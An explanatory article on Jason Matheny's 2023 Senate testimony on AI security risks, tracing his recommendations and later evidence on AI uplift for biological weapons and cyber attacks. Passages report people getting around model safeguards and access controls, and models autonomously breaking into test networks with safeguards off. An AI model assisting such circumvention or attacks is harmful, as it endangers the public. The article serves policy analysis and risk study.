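# Jason Matheny's March 2023 Senate testimony on the risks of AI

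## The hearing and what Matheny said

On 8 March 2023 Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, told a committee of the US Senate that artificial intelligence (AI) posed security threats that the country was unprepared for. He recommended eight actions in response. He gave the committee a three-page written statement, read a slightly altered version aloud, and took questions alongside two other witnesses. RAND published the written statement as CT-A2654-1.

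The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs oversees the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and, more broadly, the management of federal agencies. Its chairman in 2023, Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, had already led the passage of laws on how agencies buy AI, and much of the hearing dealt with those purchases.

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation that has worked on US national security since the 1940s. It runs four federally funded research centres, three for the Department of Defense and one for DHS. DHS chose RAND to run its centre, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, under a five-year contract worth up to $494.7 million (RAND, 2016). Matheny was therefore advising Congress about a department that pays his organisation for research. According to a footnote in the statement, the opinions are his own and the text is not a RAND research publication.

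His earlier jobs explain much of what he chose to talk about. According to the biography filed with the hearing, RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), he worked at the Center for Biosecurity and at Oxford University before becoming director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2018, Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress on AI and defence. He held three technology and security posts at once in the Biden White House, according to The Wire China (2024), and moved to RAND in July 2022.

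### The setting

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a little over three months earlier. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Most of the senators who spoke mentioned ChatGPT or the wider class of systems it belongs to.

Matheny was the only witness who spoke mainly about national security. Alexandra Reeve Givens led the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and talked about automated decisions on jobs, housing and benefits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

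The Republicans stayed away. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in for the senior Republican Rand Paul, had asked for the psychologist and author Jordan Peterson to testify by video. The official transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records the dispute. Peters said that he had received Peterson's name at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the hearing, that every witness had to interview with staff and then appear in person, and that Peterson was welcome at a later hearing. Johnson called these reasons a pretext, read out parts of Peterson's text and left. The Washington Times (2023) reported it as a walkout.

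The quarrel had little to do with Matheny, and Peterson's text included a warning about deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) before elections that resembles one of Matheny's. Because of the walkout, only Democrats and one independent, Kyrsten Sinema, questioned the witnesses. None of them asked Matheny what his proposals would cost industry or what evidence he had for the threats.

### The argument of the written statement

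In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) began from the claim that AI stands out among new technologies for how fast it is improving and how widely people can apply it. AI is a dual-use technology that could transform medicine, manufacturing and energy, but could also help people develop new cyber weapons, run large-scale disinformation campaigns and design advanced biological weapons.

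Plenty of technologies are dual use, so Matheny went on to give four reasons why AI is unusually awkward for security agencies.

One problem Matheny raised is that commercial companies drive AI development, and they often work outside the rules and relationships that govern defence work. OpenAI could release ChatGPT to the public without a licence or government review, whereas a company building a missile guidance system would have dealt with the government at every stage.

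Another challenge is that the technology tends to move faster than policy and faster than agencies can reorganise. At the same hearing, Givens gave the example of guidance on how agencies acquire and use AI, which Congress had directed the White House budget office to issue and which, as far as she knew, was still unfinished. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model than the one the senators had been discussing.

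Matheny also said that the people able to assess these systems mostly work in the private sector, and that national security agencies have rarely drawn on their expertise. For example, the people best qualified to judge whether a new model can write working attack code may well work for the company that built it. Senator Jacky Rosen, a former software developer, said that government cannot match private salaries.

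The last reason, AI's lack of intelligence signatures, is the hardest to fix. An intelligence signature is an observable trace, such as the heat of a nuclear reactor, that lets an agency recognise an activity. Matheny argued that AI lacks signatures that would distinguish benign from malicious use or deliberate misuse from accident, or that would show who was responsible. If a laboratory uses AI to predict how proteins behave, for example, its computers look much the same from outside whether the staff want a vaccine or a toxin. An agency can detect a large data centre from its power consumption and purchases, but these reveal the scale of the computing and little about its purpose. On responsibility, Matheny wrote in his testimony that AI does not permit attribution "with certainty", but told the senators "with confidence". The spoken wording is the stronger claim, since intelligence agencies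 are seldom certain about anything.

Matheny had made the same four points eight days earlier. *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) lists them in nearly identical words, but applies them jointly to AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and genetic material. The list is therefore better read as a description of fast-moving commercial technologies in general than as an analysis of AI. Before the House committee, he attributed new viruses to synthetic biology, and cyber weapons and disinformation to AI. In the Senate statement, he added biological weapons to the things AI could help design.

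Matheny then wrote that the United States led the world in AI, but that China aimed to become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and that both China and Russia were pursuing military uses.

Almost all his sources are in this last part. He cites a Stanford University ranking for the American lead, a translation of China's 2017 national plan for the Chinese target, and a 2020 RAND report for the military programmes. He cites nothing for his claims about cyber weapons, disinformation or pathogens. An opening statement of a few minutes has little room for evidence, and a claim without a footnote isn't necessarily wrong, but a senator reading the text had no sources to check for the claims that justified the recommendations.

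### The eight recommendations

Matheny addressed these to "national security organizations, including DHS". In plain words:

1. DHS should make sure that its cybersecurity strategies keep up with AI developments that affect attack and defence. So should its red teams, the groups that attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
2. Agencies should work with industry, allies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, so that international AI standards put privacy, security and safety first. Surveillance states would then find the technology harder to misuse.
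3. The government should consider a regulatory framework for AI, informed by an evaluation of risks and benefits to national security, civil liberties and competitiveness.
4. It should treat AI chips as critical infrastructure that someone could steal or subvert, and consider requirements for tracking where they go and what people use them for. AI chips are processors suited to training and running large AI models; Matheny's own term was "high-performance computing hardware".
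5. DHS and the intelligence agencies should gather and analyse far more information on the companies and public bodies working on AI in adversary states. Federal, state and local agencies, researchers and industry should agree to share information.
6. The government should bring in leading AI experts from the private sector through short-term and part-time appointments, and give them security clearances.
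7. When agencies buy or build AI systems, they should require safeguards against misbehaviour, whether an accident or an adversary causes it. They should also require privacy-preserving machine learning, which limits what a model exposes about the people in its data, and watermarking, a hidden mark that helps others detect generated text and deepfakes.
8. The country should invest more in biosecurity and biodefence, because AI might help someone design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones.

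Matheny used "consider" for the two recommendations that would put new duties on private companies generally, the regulatory framework and the tracking of chips. The other six would mostly have the government change its own spending, hiring, purchasing or intelligence work, which is easier for Congress to order and less likely to meet opposition.

Matheny did not say which agency should run the regulatory framework or how much money should go to biodefence. He gave no numerical threshold, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model above which its developer would have to report to the government. He also did not explain how to track compute, meaning the computing power behind AI and the hardware that supplies it. Two methods discussed in later debate are know-your-customer checks, which require cloud companies to establish who a customer is before serving them, and location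 verification, a technical or physical check that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be.

When Matheny read his statement aloud, he made one substantive addition, saying that outside experts should advise the government "with appropriate checks on conflicts of interest". The written text lacks those words, an obvious gap because people who understand the leading models often hold jobs or shares in the companies whose products they would assess. Answering Rosen later, he praised arrangements that let experts keep their private positions while advising agencies, but did not return to conflicts of interest.

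### What the questions brought out

Several of the positions people associate with this testimony come from Matheny's answers to senators. In reply to Richard Blumenthal, he urged caution about "open sourcing" large language models, which in 2023 meant releasing their trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Such models are now usually called open-weight. He told Maggie Hassan that they might let many more people carry out state-level hacking. He also twice recommended third-party audits, which his written statement doesn't mention.

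When Sinema asked about competition with China, Matheny was more hopeful than in his written testimony. He saw American advantages in attracting scientists and engineers from abroad and in having technologically strong allies. He said the United States and China each account for about 25 percent of world research spending, but that including allies raises the American share to about 65 percent and barely changes China's. Those figures cover all research, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

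Peters said that Matheny had "written in support of export bans on the Chinese government" and asked why they might be appropriate. An export control forbids sending a good or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. Matheny replied that AI could speed up Chinese work on pathogens and cyber attacks, and could be used for surveillance in Xinjiang and influence campaigns overseas. He did not say whether he would ban any exports, or which ones.

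Peters did not name a particular article. The closest match in Matheny's earlier testimony is narrower than what Peters described. Matheny (2020), in *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, asked the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on the equipment that factories need to make advanced chips. He thought joint controls could work because the United States and its allies produced more than 90 percent of that equipment. Abdelhady (2020), in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*, reports that the AI commission on which Matheny sat had also recommended targeted controls, preferably together with the Netherlands and Japan. CSET also records that he spoke to the New York Times about curbing the use of American-made chips for surveillance. These sources show support for restricting particular goods or uses, not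 for a general ban on exports to China.

### Disinformation

Alex Padilla, who once ran California's elections, asked how to protect elections from propaganda that is harder to detect. Matheny drew on a RAND project called Truth Decay, which studies how vulnerable democracies are to disinformation and to attacks on norms of evidence. He worried mainly that AI could cut the cost of producing false text and speech, increase their volume and speed, and make them very hard to tell from human work.

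Matheny proposed watermarking for systems whose makers cooperate and digital forensics for the rest. He added content provenance after Sinema asked about it. A watermark is a detectable pattern that the generating system builds into its output, such as a slight statistical preference for certain words. Provenance data is a record attached to a file that states where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Forensics means looking for telltale traces in material that carries neither. Matheny acknowledged that watermarks and provenance data depend on participation, which a hostile propagandist will not offer, so he wanted money for all three.

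More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos in the 2026 midterm elections carried no disclosure, Rogelberg (2026) reported in October in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Campaigns had by then spent $137 million on AI-made ads, up from almost nothing in the previous election cycle. No federal rule covered AI in politics, and Ridout and Franz (2026) blamed the missing labels on a patchwork of state laws in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. The effect on voters was still unknown in late October, according to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

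This gap came from the lack of a general duty to label the ads, not from weak forensics, since researchers identified well over a hundred of them. Matheny's seventh recommendation would not have created that duty, because it applies only to AI that federal agencies buy or develop. The counts are little help in assessing Padilla's other fear, covert foreign disinformation, because they cover campaign advertising, where nobody would expect to find it.

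### The question about artificial general intelligence

Peters closed by asking all three witnesses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant human-like AI. He asked what risks it would pose and how likely it was in the near future.

Givens declined to predict. She said advanced systems would raise the issues that government already faces, "simply supercharged", and that agencies could not yet respond properly to current harms. She had earlier given the example of a Michigan system that wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent. She reasoned that agencies unable to handle such harms were not ready to address the next generation of problems.

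Venkatasubramanian said, "AGI does not keep me up at night." He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine learning system, and thought it made no difference whether that system was an ordinary one or "some fancy AGI". He expected more powerful systems to cause the same harms as existing ones, and so expected safeguards built for the present to adjust as the technology improved.

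Matheny's answer began "I do not know", though he was not new to the subject. The Cipher Brief (2022) notes that he had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. He then named measures he thought important whether AGI was near or far: regulation that includes standards and third-party tests or audits, oversight of the hardware supply chain so governments know where large amounts of computing power go and can keep them from states with different ethical standards, and better understanding of AI among policymakers.

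The three witnesses agreed more about what to do next than they seemed to. All of them wanted independent testing and saw federal purchasing as a way to raise standards, so a committee could have written a procurement bill that satisfied all three.

The two agendas differ over Venkatasubramanian's bet that guardrails for present harms will also cover future ones. Most of the harms he and Givens described happen when a system fails, for example by misreading a scan or accusing an innocent person of fraud, while the harms that worried Matheny happen when a system works. A model that accurately helps a malicious user design a pathogen would pass a test for error or bias. If such uses are real, guardrails for present harms will not automatically cover them, and someone has to test for dangerous abilities separately. An agenda about fair decisions also has no counterpart to tracking chips. But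 the argument depends on the threats being real, and Matheny's statement gave no sources for that part. His programme would also have done nothing for the people in Michigan. Congress has limited time, so the order of priorities was a real disagreement even where the measures were compatible.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, presented a third position to the committee only in writing, in *Statement for the Record on "Artificial Intelligence"* (Thierer, 2023). He credited America's digital success to "freedom to innovate by default", strong universities, openness to foreign talent and investment, and flexible negotiation among interested parties when problems arise. For AI, he wanted government to use existing laws before adding new ones and to judge how systems perform instead of how companies design them. He argued that requiring AI to be perfectly transparent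 or explainable before launch would stifle innovation through delay and paperwork.

Thierer and Matheny both observed that AI moves faster than policy. Thierer concluded that rules written in advance would soon be obsolete, while Matheny saw a reason to prepare early. Both thought NIST should have a central role, but Thierer wanted it to convene people around voluntary practices, while Matheny also wanted the government to consider regulation.

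Thierer's approach suits harms that a court or regulator can trace and remedy afterwards. A rejected job applicant can sue under existing discrimination law if she learns that software rejected her, though Givens told the senators that people often don't know. The approach is much weaker against an engineered epidemic, where compensation comes too late and, if Matheny was right about the missing signatures, investigators might not identify who was responsible. Thierer's statement does not discuss weapons. His objection to rules made in advance still has force against the rules Matheny proposed, because the burden on developers would be certain and immediate, while the case for the danger they were meant to prevent rested that morning on the word of one well-qualified witness.

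## The warning about AI-designed pathogens

Biological weapons take up only a few lines of the written testimony. Matheny included them in his list of threats and, in his eighth recommendation, called for more biodefence spending because of the risk of AI-designed pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". He made more specific claims in his answers to Peters, recorded in the transcript of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

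His example of a dual-use tool was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape a protein folds into. He saw enormous promise in it for medicine, but feared that states with weaker taboos than democracies could use such tools to develop new pathogens. He also told Peters that people can construct pathogens more virulent or transmissible than any natural ones. He worried that China might use AI to aim a pathogen at an ethnic group.

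Some existing infections kill nearly everyone who catches them, so "more destructive" has to mean something other than more lethal. Matheny explained the idea better in a June 2023 interview, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023). He pointed out that Covid-19 killed over a million Americans with a fatality rate below 1 percent, while some pathogens kill up to 99 percent of the people they infect. He feared a virus that combined high lethality with easy transmission and a long period when carriers can infect others before they feel ill. He credited synthetic biology, not AI, with making it possible to engineer those traits.

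Eight days before the Senate hearing, Matheny had likewise attributed the danger to synthetic biology. He warned in the *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* that it could enable "a state, group, or individual" to construct viruses capable of killing many millions of people, on purpose or by accident. The House and Senate statements are compatible, since AI can speed up biology, but he gave neither committee an estimate of how much AI adds to the existing danger from synthetic biology.

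AI could add to the risk in two ways, according to expert discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). General models such as chatbots can give unskilled people some of an expert's knowledge, so more people could attempt an attack. Specialised biological models can help experts design things they could not design before, which increases the damage the most capable attackers could do. Matheny's AlphaFold example and his phrase about pathogens worse than natural ones both concern specialised design. Most experiments since 2023 have instead studied chatbots and novices. These are much easier to run because researchers can give a novice a harmless task, but cannot ethically ask an expert to build a worse virus.

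### Planning an attack

A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus adds little danger if a search engine finds the same explanation. In early demonstrations, researchers often showed that a model would give alarming answers but did not check what an ordinary search would turn up.

In the summer of 2023, a few months after the hearing, RAND ran a controlled comparison of planning a biological attack with and without a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 12 teams of three people played malicious groups. Each team received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

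Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9, half judging the biology and half the operation. The researchers combined the two scores using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a good score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other. One team scored 4.50 for its operation but 1.25 for its biology, for a combined score of 2.37.

None of the plans came close to a workable attack. Plans from the teams with a language model averaged 3.30 points, against 3.52 for the internet-only teams. Chance alone would often produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.64).

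The exercise was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Scores for the four internet-only plans ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread about six times the average difference between the groups. One of the models refused many questions, so the study partly measured the safeguards of 2023. Walsh (2024) argued that policymakers should treat such results as a guide for future research, not as conclusive.

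Mouton and colleagues also tried three teams outside the main comparison, and who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models produced some of the worst plans, despite having a model. The third, which was skilled at getting around safeguards, produced the best plan. The researchers attributed this to the team's careful reading of published papers, and its plan had also skipped a review stage that lowered the other scores.

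They also noted that terrorists have rarely managed anything of the kind. Of 209,706 attacks recorded worldwide over about 50 years, 36 involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll was zero. The record suggests planning and production are hard, but it comes almost entirely from a time when attackers had no AI to help them.

### Novices in the laboratory

On 31 December 2025, RAND published a much more pessimistic paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). It argued that safety assessments gave false comfort by treating the need for tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey described a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024, judged their guidance on producing a known virus to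 be accurate, and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

This is good evidence about what the models would write, but much weaker evidence about what a novice could do with the text, because the study did not have novices try it in a laboratory. The bomb is also an imperfect comparison, because pathogens have to be kept alive and a bomb's chemicals do not.

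*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks on safer tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

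Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. They had some reason to expect a large effect, because by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

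With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 chatbots don't turn most novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence against a modest benefit.

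Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. The increase in risk is less than proportional, presumably because an attacker needs a motive, materials and secrecy as well as skill.

AI helped much more when novices worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had no more than half an hour per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become experts. The models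 often did better alone than when novices used them.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the difference between the two trials' results is only partly explained by AI supplying knowledge but not manual skill. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, read the chat transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. One task began with a choice of materials that could be made entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the manual work with a combination that could succeed. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent, compared with 21 percent when all 56 are counted.

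The 41 percent figure may be too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at everything else. But wrong advice from the models explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes. The Active Site result is therefore already dated, and another trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

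The remaining objection is that a lack of hands-on skill and materials will stop a novice, however good the advice is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision or weeks alone, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. It argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills.

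This reply applies better to copying a known pathogen than to designing a new one, which was the danger Matheny emphasised. A new design has no tested instructions, so its maker would probably face the undocumented failures that take years to learn to solve. The reply also leaves out how hard it is to get materials and equipment, which the Active Site trial supplied.

Automated laboratories might eventually remove some of the manual work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design and run 36,000 experiments, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). But experts told NTI that most remote laboratories could automate only particular workflows and could not move flexibly between tasks.

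### What AI developers have found

Developers run their own trials before releasing models, and some results have become more worrying. Anthropic found no significant benefit from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), participants using Claude Opus 4 in 2025 scored 2.53 times as high as a control group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that these results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that such trials had very few participants, for example eight to ten.

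Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent, small trial of whether novices planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus got more help from the company's new Beam model than from Kimi K3, a rival model. The group using Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to judge how much danger its release would add, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with an internet search. Also, if every developer has to show only that its model is about as dangerous as the last one, a series of small increases in danger could pass without anyone measuring the total. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these trials should provide better evidence than written plans.

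### New designs in expert hands

The evidence on design, Matheny's main concern, consists mostly of demonstrations. Stanford researchers have used generative AI to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. The work confirms that AI can help design a functioning virus, which Matheny could not have shown the senators in 2023, but not that AI can design one that spreads among people and makes them sicker than natural viruses do. Human immune systems and human contact are much harder to model than a dish of bacteria.

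General models are also becoming useful for design, which makes the two routes harder to distinguish. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on tasks that included designing pieces of DNA and evading the screening of DNA orders. An expert might now get help from the same chatbot as a novice. President Biden's October 2023 executive order had treated specialised models as the greater concern, setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

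Some evidence from actual use of AI supports Matheny's focus on states. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more dangerous. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company saw the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely got around its access controls, not as a sign of an imminent threat.

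Anthropic also found it hard to determine what the researchers intended, even though it could see the conversations and the accounts behind them, an advantage an outside agency would not have. This fits Matheny's point about missing intelligence signatures.

In the interview with Schneider and Hauser, Matheny said that governments don't always act strategically, so a state might build a contagious weapon even though it could infect its own people. He said that Soviet laboratories worked on potentially world-ending pathogens partly because the projects brought scientists prestige, promotions and interesting problems. If he was right, deterrence offers less protection than it seems to, and tools that make such projects easier are dangerous even for governments with no sensible use for the resulting weapons to have.

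Hooker and co-authors at the AI company Cohere reviewed earlier research on chatbots and biological design tools. They found it young, often speculative and limited in its methods, and concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk. The laboratory trials have since addressed part of this criticism for chatbots. It still applies to design tools, because no comparable trial has tested the step from a computer design to a dangerous human pathogen.

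### Ethnic targeting and China

Matheny's most speculative claim was that AI could help a state find ways to target an ethnic group. He mentioned genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA to find variants that are more common in those with a particular trait. AI could speed up such searches.

The biological objection is that most human genetic variation occurs within populations, and ethnic groups overlap genetically. A variant common in one group usually also occurs in many people outside it and is absent from many people within it. Better software cannot change the lack of a clean genetic boundary, and a contagious pathogen would also evolve as it spread. An attacker who accepted many unintended victims might settle for a difference in average risk, but such a weapon would be far less precise than the phrase suggests.

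Matheny also told Peters that China had historically invested in biological weapons and had shown interest in ethnically targeted ones. The US State Department supported the first claim in its annual arms control compliance reports from around the time of the hearing. It assessed that China had once run an offensive programme, said it could not determine whether China had eliminated that programme, and raised concerns about military research with possible weapons uses. On the second claim, a 2017 Chinese military textbook raises the possibility of genetic attacks on specific ethnic groups, which is evidence of interest but not of a weapons project.

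### Biodefence money and DNA screening

The case for biodefence spending is stronger than the case for any particular AI threat. Earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine development would help whether a pathogen came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attacker. Attacking is also cheaper than defending. Mouton and colleagues cite an estimate that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion.

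Even so, one of the most prominent federal decisions on biodefence funding went against Matheny's advice. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. Developers can adapt mRNA vaccines quickly, which makes them especially useful against a new pathogen. The department argued that other vaccine technologies were safer and more effective. The cuts covered only one programme, so they don't show how biodefence spending changed overall.

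DNA screening is a cheaper defence that works when a computer design is turned into physical material. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence resembles part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

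The gap remained in September 2026. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, cited weak DNA screening and weak rules for risky research among the problems the five Anthropic cases had exposed. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, screening is still not mandatory across the whole private market. An attacker with private money can therefore look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

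## The warning about cyber weapons, and testing models before release

An AI model that writes code can in principle do much more of the attacker's work in a cyber attack than in a biological one, because a cyber weapon is entirely software. A biological attacker has to turn a design into physical material, which gives defenders a chance to intervene.

Matheny made this argument when Maggie Hassan asked him how AI was changing cyber threats, a question she tied to hospitals and electricity grids. According to the transcript of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he said the public had noticed large language models writing poems and stories, but their ability to write software could matter more for security. Engineers were already using them to write a growing share of new code. If that continued, he thought it "quite possible" that many more people would gain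 offensive cyber abilities that only state programmes then had. The tools would produce software at scale and would take much less technical skill to use.

That answer contains two predictions. AI could make attacks cheaper and therefore more numerous, and it could give unskilled attackers the sophistication of a state. The first could come true without the second, and it would still be a serious problem. Matheny made a more modest claim about skill later in the hearing, when he told Jacky Rosen that "relatively moderately skilled programmers" would write more sophisticated attack code, and write it faster.

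Matheny told Hassan that the same tools could also scale up defence. He did not predict whether defenders would keep up with attackers, saying, "I do not know the answer to that question."

### More attacks, at lower cost

The predicted surge was still hard to see in September 2026. Martin (2026) reported that month, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

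Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers combined automation software originally designed for red teams with cheap open-weight models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Victims in several sectors suffered anything from outages to compromised systems. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited only known weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

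Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described a similar trend in November. He said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, Johnson reports. AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure, the danger Hassan had asked about, may come next. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces them within two years.

The size of the rise is uncertain, because "a marked rise" gives no figure and CrowdStrike counted groups rather than attacks. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such groups. Still, a government agency and a private company both saw attackers using AI for more of their work, and Matheny's first prediction looks right.

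The fall in cost also changes who is at risk. Johnson writes that attackers no longer face any meaningful financial limit when they choose targets. A small clinic or town council now has much less reason than before to hope that it isn't worth a hacker's time.

### Whether novices gain the skill of a state

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. This programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An attacker needs to find vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills.

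*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked this against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Glasswing had also led to a sharp increase in spending on the search for flaws. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already checked the code.

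These results mostly show what a model can do when professionals use it, whereas Matheny was worried about amateurs. One person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that, with simpler instructions, Mythos could find more than earlier models could, which lowers the barrier to entry. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported the same month that much still depended on how well people directed the models and checked their results.

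By December, models needed much less direction, at least in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

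Thesis9 also lists the test's limits. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Besides breaking in, a state programme has to pick useful targets, stay hidden and make sense of what it steals. Even so, it doesn't take much skill to give the model an instruction and wait five hours. Something close to the tool Matheny described now exists, and amateurs lack it mainly because they can't easily get it without its safeguards.

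The attacks seen outside the laboratory have been cruder. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said the tools gave attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. But Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker chose the target, gave a model very basic instructions and had a way in after 90 minutes. The weakness was ordinary, so the attack was nowhere near state-level work. Still, AI supplied routine hacking skill that the attacker would otherwise have needed.

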